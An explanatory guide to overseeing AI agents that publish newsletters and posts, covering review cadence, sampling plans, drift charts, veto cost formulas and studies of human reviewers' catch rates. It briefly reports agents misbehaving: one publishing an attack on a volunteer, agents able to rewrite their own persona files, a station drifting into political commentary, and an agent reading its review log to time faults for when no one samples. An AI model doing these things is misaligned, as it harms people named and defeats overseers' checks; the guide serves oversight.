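# Overseeing AI Agents That Publish Regularly in Public

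## Publishing agents and the choices their overseers make

A publishing agent is an AI system that repeatedly writes and posts public text on its own schedule or initiative. Some produce newsletters, some run social network accounts, and some answer questions in online communities. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, and an item is a single newsletter issue, post, reply or message. Well-known examples of publishing agents are Claude's Corner, a newsletter written by an Anthropic model, and the AI Village, a group of agents that work in public on goals set by a charity.

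Most items an agent publishes could do little harm on their own, and an operator who reads every one before publication may spend more time than the agent saves. Yet a few agents have defamed people, spread false claims or annoyed strangers. An overseer's job is largely to decide where to direct limited human attention.

### How a publishing agent works

A language model does nothing until a program sends it text, so the cycle starts with a trigger. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, provides two. One is the heartbeat, a periodic wake-up. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes. At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a standing instruction to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing on the list needs doing, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. The other trigger is the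 cron job, a task that runs at a set time, such as seven every morning.

Next the software assembles what the model will read. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, lists the main pieces: a persona file (a text file that tells the agent who it is and how to behave), an operating manual, a long-term memory file and daily logs. All are plain text, and the agent can edit any of them. The software also adds outside material, such as search results, news pages or the thread the agent is about to answer.

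The model then writes a draft and may check it against a list of criteria. Finally, it outputs a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program carries out the request by sending the text to the newsletter service or social network. Because the program does the sending, the operator can oversee what gets published by making the program hold the text until somebody has looked at it.

An agent can run the whole publishing cycle for very little money. I am AI's *Hello world* introduces a weekly newsletter whose agent researches the week's AI news every Sunday, writes an issue of at least 1,500 words, reviews it against an editorial checklist, publishes it and notifies its owner. The owner estimates that this costs about $10 a month and says their only weekly task is reading one notification email. In a rich country, paying someone to check the newsletter for two hours a month would usually cost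 more than the agent.

The self-check in that cycle is a weak substitute for a second reader because the model may miss its own mistakes. *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, describes an agent that a reporter built to imitate her editor's columns. She had it compare its work with real columns, and its arguments became more concrete and substantive. It still made about one factual error every two columns, which she thought was not much worse than a human writer.

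The word "autonomous" may overstate how much initiative such agents show. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several OpenClaw agents in a laboratory for two weeks and found that the agents rarely set themselves tasks, even when told to act autonomously. Instead, they asked their owners for instructions, and scheduled jobs often failed to start. Early bugs caused some of these problems. A few months later, in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept thirteen agents posting for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, at roughly 400 sessions each, or one every 25 minutes. Those agents had a schedule and a plain written instruction, which is all that most regular publishing needs.

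### The four choices

An operator makes four choices about oversight, if only by leaving things as they are.

The review cadence is the share of items that a reviewer checks and how soon before or after publication the check happens. The reviewer may be a person or another model. Approving each item before publication can prevent harm altogether, but every post adds to the reviewer's work. A reviewer who watches while the agent runs lets items go out by default and pauses the agent when something looks wrong. This cuts short a run of bad items, but usually only after the first has appeared. Checking all items or a sample after publication takes the least work and can be done in one sitting, but by then the only remedies are to correct or retract items and change the agent's instructions. Operators can combine these approaches. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the Village's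 agents need approval for outreach (messages to or posts aimed at people who did not contact the agent first) but not for replies to people who wrote to them.

The veto threshold is how bad, or how likely to be bad, an item must be before the reviewer stops it. A reviewer who stops anything doubtful will hold back many harmless items, and an agent that posts about the day's news is much less useful if its posts arrive late. If the threshold is very high, the reviewer spends time reading everything but stops almost nothing, so the operator gets little protection.

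An escalation rule defines which events must go to a person with more authority or must pause the agent. A legal complaint is an obvious candidate. In an organisation, a junior editor might have to pass the complaint to a lawyer. A hobbyist who runs an agent alone has nobody to pass it to, so the rule is useful only for pausing the agent.

The incident record is a written account of an item that did harm, or of a near miss, meaning a bad item caught before it did harm. It includes the cause and what the operator did about it. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote for companies, makes a similar distinction between an AI incident, which leads to harm, and an AI hazard, which plausibly could. But the harms it lists include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. A record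 limited to harms this serious would leave out a newsletter that got a shop's closing date wrong, and small errors like this are most of what a publishing agent's operator has to learn from.

### What makes an item low-stakes

An item is low-stakes if its likely worst result is small, affects few people and can be corrected. These criteria are close to the ones the OECD uses for the severity of harm from AI, which are the harm's gravity, the number of people it affects, and how far anyone can restore the earlier situation. The OECD treats likelihood separately, which is worth doing here too, because an accusation of a crime would be a high-stakes item even if the model were very unlikely to make one.

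How easily an operator can correct a published error depends a good deal on the medium. An operator can edit a web page within minutes, but can correct an email sent to two thousand people only by sending another and hoping that the same people open it.

There should be a separate test for whether the item names a private person. The Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault* explains that under United States law, famous and powerful people who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", which in practice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, while a private person need only prove negligence. The Digital Media Law Project adds that repeating somebody else's defamatory statement can itself be defamatory. This is a serious matter for agents that mostly summarise what others have written. The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code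 of Ethics* (2014) likewise gives private people a greater right to control information about themselves than public figures have.

All these tests apply to each item, not to the channel as a whole. Suppose a weekly newsletter about local events lists eleven concerts, then summarises a forum thread in which someone accuses a named café owner of pocketing the takings from a charity night. The concert listings are harmless, but the accusation could put the café owner out of business. An operator who had classed the whole newsletter as harmless and stopped reading it would miss the accusation.

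The startup Andon Labs gave four AI models a music radio station each and let them choose the songs and the talk for about six months. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the station run by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 began naming the victim of a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis and condemning the White House on air. This would have been hard to predict from the brief to run a radio station.

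In AI alignment research, "low-stakes" has a further sense that involves time. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that stakes are low when no small group of decisions matters much by itself and only average behaviour over a long period counts. He uses ρ for the most value one decision can lose, and k for the number of decisions the system makes before its overseers can retrain it on what went wrong. The setting is low-stakes only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

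Christiano was writing about training AI systems, but the product of ρ and k also applies well to publishing. ρ is the most harm that one item can do, and k is roughly the detection delay, measured as the time or number of items between the first bad item and its discovery. Checking after publication is enough when ρ is small, as long as someone actually does it; otherwise k has no limit. If ρ is large, even one bad item does too much harm, so only a check before publication helps. Christiano also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can go badly wrong, deteriorating "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people fail to understand.

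### Three invented channels

Publishing volume changes the drawbacks of each of the four choices, as three invented channels illustrate. The first is a weekly newsletter emailed to subscribers. The second is a social account that posts five times a day. The third is a stream of 30 replies a day in an online community, where the agent answers questions members have asked the whole community. These replies count as outreach because the members did not contact the agent.

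The last column of the table assumes an illustrative defect rate of 1%. The defect rate is the share of items that should not have been published as they stood.

| Channel | Items a week | Items a year | Defective items a year at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly newsletter | 1 | 52 | about 0.5 |
| Social account | 35 | 1,825 | about 18 |
| Community replies | 210 | 10,950 | about 110 |

An operator who checks once a week finds one new issue of the newsletter but 210 new replies. Comparing only these counts makes the newsletter look somewhat less risky than it is. One issue contains many more claims than one reply, so its defect rate is probably higher, and it reaches every subscriber at once.

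### What changes over months

Errors accumulate even if the agent gets no worse. At the rate the Platformer reporter observed, a weekly column would contain about 26 factual errors in a year. If the errors were independent, about 39% of the columns would have at least one (1 − e^−0.5). Her estimate rests on one agent and an informal count, and many such errors will be trivial. Still, an operator who stops reading after three good issues has learned rather little about the agent.

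The agent may also change, for example because of the conversation history that builds up while it runs. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models for persona drift, a gradual move away from a model's starting character, using 57 long AI coding sessions. Among Anthropic's models, stronger drift sometimes came with longer outputs and poorer compliance with technical requirements. These findings may not apply to publishing, which is quite different from coding, and an agent that starts afresh for each issue avoids drift caused by accumulated history. OpenClaw can use a fresh session for each heartbeat, but by default it keeps the history.

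A fresh session does not help if the stored files have changed. An agent's memory eventually grows too long for the model to read, so the agent has to summarise it, and later summarise the summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge drifts from the truth as it is repeatedly summarised. It proposes measuring the drift as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and of a trusted reference record, which requires somebody to have kept such a record. Binksmith mentions that an agent will also sometimes forget that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

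Edits to the persona file can do more than either. Wilson and colleagues gave four agents the same model and files except for the persona. The agents' average post or comment length ranged from 9 to 261 words. An agent with an argumentative persona used about three times as many phrases of disagreement per sentence as one with the default settings. With only one agent per persona and one week of posting, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences are too large to be due to chance alone. An agent that can rewrite its persona file can therefore change its own editorial policy. Wilson and colleagues denied all thirteen agents that permission, citing the case of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software volunteer.

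Some of the resulting faults are noticeable only when a reviewer compares several items. The Decoder reports that on the station run by Google's Gemini, the phrase "Stay in the manifest" went from 80 to 229 uses a day and appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row. A reviewer who heard one segment would have found the phrase odd and let it pass. The station run by OpenAI's GPT stayed competent and reserved throughout, so drift is not inevitable. The experiment cannot show which models are prone to drift, because it had only one station per model and models were changed along the way.

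People also check an agent's work less closely as its good record grows. A reviewer who has approved two hundred harmless replies has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless and will tend to read it faster. Readers who followed the links in the first few issues of a newsletter stop once the links have always supported the text, and they begin to repeat its claims. A false sentence can then do more damage in the tenth month than in the first, and the reviewer is less likely to catch it.

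Evidence on how to make the four choices is uneven. Sampling mathematics gives exact answers, but only for a defect rate that the operator has to guess. Experiments measure how many faults people and models catch, usually over hours rather than months. Researchers and companies have watched only a few agents for months. Commercial publishers that automate news at scale mostly describe their own results. Case reports show that a certain harm can happen, but not how often. Newsrooms have decades of practice in referring doubtful stories to senior editors, but they developed it for human writers. Platform rules and the law specify what an operator must do, which may not be what works. Published corrections count only the errors that somebody noticed.

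## What sampling mathematics says about how often to review

Anyone who checks only some of an agent's items needs to know how long a fault could go unnoticed. Factory engineers had the same problem in the 1940s, when they could not test every part on a production line, and much of the mathematics below comes from their work. Treating the results as orders of magnitude is safest, since the defect rate is a guess.

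### How long a bad item goes unnoticed

A reviewer discovers a bad item only if the agent produces one, the reviewer happens to check it, and the reviewer recognises the fault. Call the defect rate p, the share of items checked f, and the reviewer's catch rate s, meaning the share of bad items the reviewer recognises on reading them. If these are independent, each item leads to a discovery with probability fsp. All n items pass without a discovery with probability (1 − fsp)^n, so the chance of catching at least one bad item is

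1 − (1 − fsp)^n

The average wait for the first catch is 1/(fsp) items, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six.

Suppose that 1% of the social account's posts are bad and that a reviewer checks a random 10% of posts and recognises 70% of the bad ones. (The 70% is only an illustration; experiments on reviewers give measured catch rates.) Then fsp is 0.0007, and the average wait until the reviewer first catches a bad post is about 1,430 posts, or 286 days at five posts a day. The reviewer has a 28% chance of catching nothing in a year, during which the agent publishes about 18 bad posts. Checking every post cuts the average wait to about 29 days.

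| Channel | Average wait, checking 10% | Average wait, checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly newsletter | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| Social account | 286 days | 29 days |
| Community replies | 48 days | 5 days |

The operator doesn't know p, which determines these waits, but the expected number of bad posts up to the first catch doesn't depend on it. Multiplying the wait, counted in posts, by p gives 1/(fs), which is about 14 on these figures. If the share of bad posts suddenly rose to a fifth, the reviewer would notice after about 14 days instead of 286, but about 14 bad posts would still have appeared. An operator can therefore choose f without guessing p, by deciding how many bad posts of the kind they fear they could tolerate before catching one. If they could tolerate none, they would need to check posts before publication.

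Harold Dodge, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, chose f differently, as Hryniewicz (2011) describes in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*. Dodge picked an unacceptable defect rate and a number of items, then set f so that sampling had only a small chance of missing a shift to that rate over that many items. Suppose an operator wants a 90% chance of noticing within a week that a fifth of the social account's posts have turned bad. With a catch rate of 70%, the reviewer has to check about 45% of posts, or 16 a week, which may take only a quarter of an hour.

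### What a clean run proves

Most operators start by reading everything and stop once the agent seems reliable. How much have they learned by then? If the defect rate is p, the chance of n clean items in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest defect rate that is still compatible with the clean run at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. For n above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

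Thirteen clean weekly issues of a newsletter, a quarter's worth, are consistent with a true defect rate as high as about 21%, assuming the reviewer misses nothing. (The rule of three would give 23%.) If the reviewer catches only 70% of defects, that bound covers only the defects they would catch, so the operator has to divide it by 0.7, which gives 29%. Showing that the defect rate is below 1% takes 299 clean items even with a perfect reviewer. The community replies reach that number in ten days and the social account in two months, but the newsletter needs almost six years.

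An agent may also pass a trial and then fail in use simply because it publishes far more than anyone tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes this point about pre-release tests of models, which often use orders of magnitude fewer questions than the models receive after release. If one reply in a thousand is bad, a trial of 50 replies has a 95% chance of containing no bad ones, and the agent will then post about 11 bad replies in its first year.

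A single bad item is weaker evidence about the defect rate than most people would expect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares how far a clean test and a single observed harm should shift belief between two possible failure rates. Suppose an agent's defect rate is either 1% or 2%. Fifty clean checks favour the lower rate by about 1.7 to 1, while one bad item among fifty favours the higher rate by only 1.2 to 1. One bad item among a hundred favours the lower rate, because it matches a 1% defect rate exactly. But a bad item also reveals a kind of mistake the agent can make, which no clean run could have shown, so the operator should usually spend more time finding its cause than recalculating the defect rate.

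An operator might instead run a trial first and let the agent publish alone only if it passes. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) calculate how many expert judgements the trial needs when one model drafts and another scores the drafts. The number grows with the inverse square of the quality margin, the gap between the error rate the operator will tolerate and the actual one. If the tolerance is 5%, an agent with a 4% error rate needs roughly four times as many judgements as one with 3%. Cho and Sun also prove that extra machine checking cannot replace these judgements. In their test on questions about financial reports, the share of answers they could safely release without review rose from 2.5% to 24% as expert judgements accumulated, with an error rate of about 1.2%. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores from the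 checking model either broke the 5% limit or released almost nothing. The guarantee holds only while both models and their settings stay fixed, so an agent that edits its own persona file invalidates it.

Ordinary confidence bounds also assume that the operator fixed the number of checks in advance. An operator who looks at the tally each week and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. Anytime-valid methods avoid this because their bounds hold however often the operator looks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies such a method to labels produced by language models, with people re-checking between 5% and 20% of them. Even 5% is about 500 human checks, which equals almost ten years of issues for a weekly newsletter.

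### Dodge's plan: full checking until a clean run

In 1943, Dodge published CSP-1 (short for continuous sampling plan), a rule for switching between checking every item and checking only a sample.

1. Check every item until i items in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of items.
3. On finding a bad item, correct or remove it and go back to checking everything.

The share of items that the reviewer ends up checking follows from the average length of each stage. At a constant defect rate p, full checking lasts on average (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items. Sampling lasts 1/(fp) items, since each item has a chance fp of being both sampled and bad. The reviewer checks every item in one stage and a fraction f in the other, and the average share inspected simplifies to

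f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With p = 2%, i = 50 and f = 1/10, full checking lasts about 87 items on average and sampling lasts 500, of which the reviewer reads 50. The reviewer therefore reads about 137 of every 587 items, or 23%. The other 77% are published unread, and 2% of those are defective, so about 1.5% of all items are published with undetected defects. The table shows the results for other defect rates.

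| Defect rate | Share inspected | Bad items let through, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

At a steady defect rate of 10%, the plan has the reviewer checking every item nearly all the time, so few bad items escape. The worst steady rate is about 4%, at which about 2.2% of published items are bad. These figures assume that the reviewer checks items before publication. If the review happens afterward, the plan still sets how much to check, but readers have already seen the bad items.

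The plan suits the social account, where 50 clean posts take ten days, and the community replies, where 50 take less than two. The newsletter would need nearly a year of perfect issues to reach the sampling stage, and the first bad issue found after that would delay sampling by another year. A sampling plan is pointless for one item a week, so the operator should read every issue or accept the risk.

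Even on a busier channel, the formulas describe long-run behavior. Mayureesawan simulated production runs of 200 to 15,000 items and found the CSP-1 formulas very accurate from 2,000 items upward. The social account takes 13 months to publish that many. Over shorter periods, the reviewer reads more than the formula predicts because the plan starts with checking every item.

Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single bad item the plan's weakest point because it makes the workload erratic. In a later version, CSP-2, the reviewer returns to full checking only if they find another bad item within the next k items. This tolerates an isolated slip but gives less protection if the agent suddenly gets worse. For a hobbyist with a day job, the steadier workload may be worth the weaker protection, since people abandon plans that require ten days of full checking without notice.

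### Noticing slow drift with a running score

CSP-1 responds to each bad item the same way, whatever came before it. A reviewer needs a method that adds up evidence over time to notice that an agent has gradually gone from one bad post in a hundred to one in twenty. The usual method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which hospitals use to monitor surgical results. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the version for outcomes that are either good or bad.

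The score starts at zero. After checking each item, the reviewer adds a weight to the score and resets it to zero if it would become negative. The weights depend on an acceptable defect rate and the smallest unacceptable one. If these rates are 1% and 5%, a bad item adds ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.61, and a clean item adds ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.04. When the score reaches a limit, here 3, the reviewer investigates.

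Suppose a bad post raises the score from zero to 1.61. Fifteen clean posts lower it to 0.99, and a second bad post raises it to 2.60. Twelve more clean posts lower it to 2.11. A third bad post, the 30th post checked, raises it to 3.71, which is over the limit and triggers an alarm. If the bad posts had been 50 posts apart, there would have been no alarm, because 40 clean posts are enough to cancel the effect of one bad post.

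With these settings, an agent whose defect rate stays at 1% will cause a false alarm about once every 1,100 checked posts. If the rate rises to 5%, the alarm comes after about 63 checked posts on average. For the social account, that takes 13 days if the reviewer reads every post, but four months if the reviewer reads 10% of them. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Hubig and colleagues suggest setting the limit by simulating many sequences at the acceptable defect rate, recording the highest score in each, and choosing a limit that only a small share of those scores, such as 5%, exceeds. A spreadsheet can do this. Because reviewers miss some faults, both defect rates should be rates of recognised faults, which are lower than the true rates.

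The method needs many observations. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 cases a year and found that most of their charts had little chance of detecting a real decline within the year, especially at the smallest hospitals. A weekly newsletter publishes 52 issues a year, which is close to the middle group. Its operator would do better to score each factual claim than each issue. That might give 20 or 30 observations a week, although errors within one issue tend to share a source, so they are not independent.

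An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests responding with recalibration, an audit, human review or suspending a feature. The operator of a publishing agent, for example, could stop it from posting until somebody has read the last fifty posts. The paper also lists reasons why a deployed model's behaviour may change, including new users, changed source material and model updates.

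The chart can track something a program measures, such as post length or another model's quality score. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published practice, reports that most monitoring relies on such indirect measures because reliable human judgements come late or never. These measures are better at revealing that something has changed than at showing whether the change does harm. A compromise is to combine many model judgements with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests this on a small question-answering model that begins to receive questions it cannot answer. The combination raised the alarm significantly sooner.

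### When review before publication pays

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. Let H be the average harm of a bad item in money, c the cost of the reviewer's time per item, w the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly stops, and V the value lost each time that happens. Checking an item before publication prevents harm worth psH on average. It costs c, plus (1 − p)wV for wrong vetoes. The check therefore pays when

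psH > c + (1 − p)wV

Suppose a reviewer who costs $30 an hour takes one minute to read a post, so c is $0.50. Suppose also that p is still 1%, s is still 70%, and the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of good posts, each worth $1. The right-hand side is then about $0.52, and review pays if a bad post does more than about $74 of harm on average. A wrong concert date does less harm than that, but a false accusation against a shopkeeper might do $10,000 of harm. If even one post in a thousand contained such an accusation, review would be worth many times its cost.

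Checking after publication prevents only the share of harm that a later correction can undo. Call this share r. The check then pays when psrH > c. If a bad post does $100 of harm and a prompt correction undoes 80% of it, checking afterwards gains about 6 cents a post, against 18 cents for checking beforehand. If others have already copied the post and a correction undoes only 10%, checking afterwards loses 43 cents a post. The difference between checking before and after is

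ps(1 − r)H − (1 − p)wV

minus whatever the delay costs. The reviewer's time cancels out, so once an operator has decided to read an item at all, the case for reading it before publication rests on how reversible the harm is and how much a late post is worth. In the example with r at 80%, checking first is better unless holding the post back costs more than 12 cents.

When a check finds a bad item, the operator can fix its cause, which may prevent the next ten. These formulas leave out that benefit, so every kind of checking is more valuable than they imply, especially in an agent's first weeks, when easily fixed faults are most common.

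If p is constant, every check is worth the same, so if one is worth its cost, they all are. Hryniewicz reports this as a general result: when quality is constant and costs simply add up, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything if p is above a break-even rate and nothing if it is below. In the example, that rate is about 0.74%. Sampling is worthwhile only if quality varies around the break-even rate. The quality of an agent's posts probably does vary this way, and the operator does not know p at first, so the main purpose of reading a tenth of the posts is to find out whether to read all of them.

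### When a veto pays

Once the reviewer has read an item, the cost of reading it no longer matters. What remains is the reviewer's estimate, b, of the probability that the item is bad. Publishing it risks the harm that no correction could undo, b(1 − r)H. Stopping it risks the loss of a good item, (1 − b)V. The reviewer should stop the item when

b > V / (V + (1 − r)H)

A wrong opening time in a post does perhaps $5 of harm, 80% of it reversible. If the post is worth $1, the reviewer should stop it only when the time is more likely wrong than right. If a post of the same value makes an accusation that could do $10,000 of harm, 10% of it reversible, the reviewer should stop it when the chance that the accusation is wrong exceeds about one in 9,000. Nobody can judge probabilities that small, so in practice the reviewer should stop every such accusation they have not confirmed.

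Under the formula, stopping a whole newsletter issue worth $200 because of the same accusation would require a probability above 2%. Cutting only the paragraph that contains it, worth perhaps $1, brings the threshold back to one in 9,000. The reviewer can therefore act on much fainter doubts if the publishing software lets them delete a paragraph and send the rest.

The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for b. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that each of their answers was correct. On a benchmark of questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points for one of the best-calibrated models and almost 60 for the worst.

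### Where the assumptions fail

The CSP-1 formulas assume statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as a constant defect rate with every item independent of the others. A publishing agent's output is likely to violate both conditions.

Errors cluster because their causes persist. An agent that has saved a false claim in its memory file may repeat it in every post until somebody deletes it. Suppose the social account's 18 bad posts in a year all come within four days. A reviewer who samples 10% still has about a 73% chance of catching at least one, much the same as if they were spread out. But readers see 18 false posts in a row, and a clean sample from any other week would have falsely reassured the operator. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, made the same objection to Abraham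 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's sampling plans. These plans guarantee a good average even when quality is unstable, but the output can still be so "spotty" that the average means little. The plans take one random item from each successive block, and operators can do the same with posts. They would learn more about the year by checking one random post from every two days than by checking 35 posts from a single week.

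The defect rate also changes, sometimes overnight. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still limits the share of bad items when the defect rate isn't stable, though the limit is higher. With i = 50 and f = 1/10, the formula in Hryniewicz's review gives a limit of 15%, compared with 2.2% for a steady defect rate. Reaching that limit would take an all-knowing "evil demon" who produced bad items only while the reviewer was sampling. No ordinary fault behaves like that, but an agent that can read the review log has some of the information the demon would need. It is therefore sensible to keep the log where the agent can't read it. A known change, such as a new prompt or model, should restart the count of clean items, since the old ones came from what is in effect a different agent.

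Reviewers' misses do more damage than the catch rate alone suggests, because they also make the agent's record look better than it is. If the reviewer in the CSP-1 example recognises only 70% of bad items, the clean runs come sooner, so the plan has the reviewer read 18% of items instead of 23%. The share of bad items getting through rises from 1.5% to 1.7%.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%, but two copies of the same model might catch hardly more than one copy would alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that models trained on similar data make correlated errors and rate their own output more favourably. It recommends having people audit a sample of the reviewing models' judgments, as factories do when they have too many goods to inspect each one.

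The operator can also use such an audit to correct a model's estimate of the defect rate. Suppose the reviewing model accepts 95% of posts, and a human audit shows that it accepts 97% of good posts and 30% of bad ones. The share of good posts is then (0.95 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.30), or 97%, so the true defect rate is about 3%, not the 5% given by counting rejections. Choi and colleagues studied this correction and found that it seldom saves human work. Across 56 pairings of one model judging another on a text benchmark, only six needed fewer human judgements than having people check a random sample. On the benchmark with images, none did. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate yet be almost useless for telling good from bad. The tests used multiple-choice questions, where right and wrong are clear, and newsletters are probably harder to judge.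 A model that is too unreliable to measure the defect rate may still be good at picking out posts for a person to read.

### Choosing items by risk

Random sampling is almost useless against rare, severe harm. Suppose one post in 10,000 defames somebody, so that the social account's agent publishes such a post about once every five and a half years. A reviewer who checks 10% of posts and catches 70% of the defamatory ones among them would miss 93% of all defamatory posts and wait 78 years on average for the first catch. Even reading every post after publication would be too late to prevent harm to the person named.

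Posts that name a private person or accuse somebody are easy for a program to pick out and far more likely than others to do severe harm. Suppose a filter marks 5% of posts, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who reads every marked post before publication, plus a random 5% of the rest, still reads just under 10% of the total, but the chance of stopping a dangerous post rises from 7% to 57%. Dangerous posts can still get through if the reviewer misses them or the filter fails to mark them.

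The random 5% reveals those failures. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the defect rate, provided that the operator weights each group by its size. If 5% of posts are marked, and 10% of those and 0.5% of the others are bad, the overall rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 1%. An operator who used the share of bad posts among those checked would get more than 5% and might shut down a decent agent. Choi and colleagues tested this kind of weighting by sorting a model's answers into groups by its stated confidence, which did not have to be accurate for the method to work. With 200 human checks, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they divided the checks in proportion to group size, and 4.6 when they gave every group the same number.

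When there are too many risky items to read, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that reviewers rank them by multiplying the probability that an item is wrong by how easily it could be fixed and by its severity, then dividing by the time a check takes. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough reviewer time to check 144. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both left about 60% unread, close to the minimum possible with 144 checks. But the full formula selected more errors that could be fixed, so it left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for risk alone.

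Despite that gain, the errors left unread were more severe overall than under ranking by risk alone. The formula favoured wrong numbers, which are simple to correct, and in one detailed run every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied went unread. Park and colleagues counted only corrections as successes, but a reviewer who reads a post before publication can also hold back one that nobody knows how to fix. Before publication, an operator should therefore leave ease of fixing out of the ranking and use probability times severity, divided by reading time. After publication, the operator should include ease of fixing, for the same reason that r appears in the cost formula. An hour spent on a false claim that the operator can still correct does more good than an hour spent on one that has already done all its damage.

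## Experiments on how well people and models review

The calculations so far are based on a reviewer who recognises 70% of bad items. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents had lower catch rates, some of them far lower. Nearly all of this research concerns coding agents, which either ask for permission to run commands or hand over finished programs, so the figures apply only partly to newsletters and posts.

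### People who supervise agents

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve each command that might do harm. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% for commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after 50 or more prompts.

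This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing human approval with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. But even if the testers had caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still have approved almost three quarters of them.

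People do better when they have time and a finished piece of work to examine. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 cases in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall.

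Participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have.

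A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Psychologists knew of these problems long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at stepping in. Laboratory studies of visual search also found a rare-target effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, when targets are rare.

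The rare-target effect makes it harder for reviewers to catch an agent's defects when the agent makes few of them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had an obvious one. At a defect rate of 1%, a reviewer of the social account reads 99 good posts for each bad one, and probably catches a smaller share of the defects than the participants did. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to an operator's situation.

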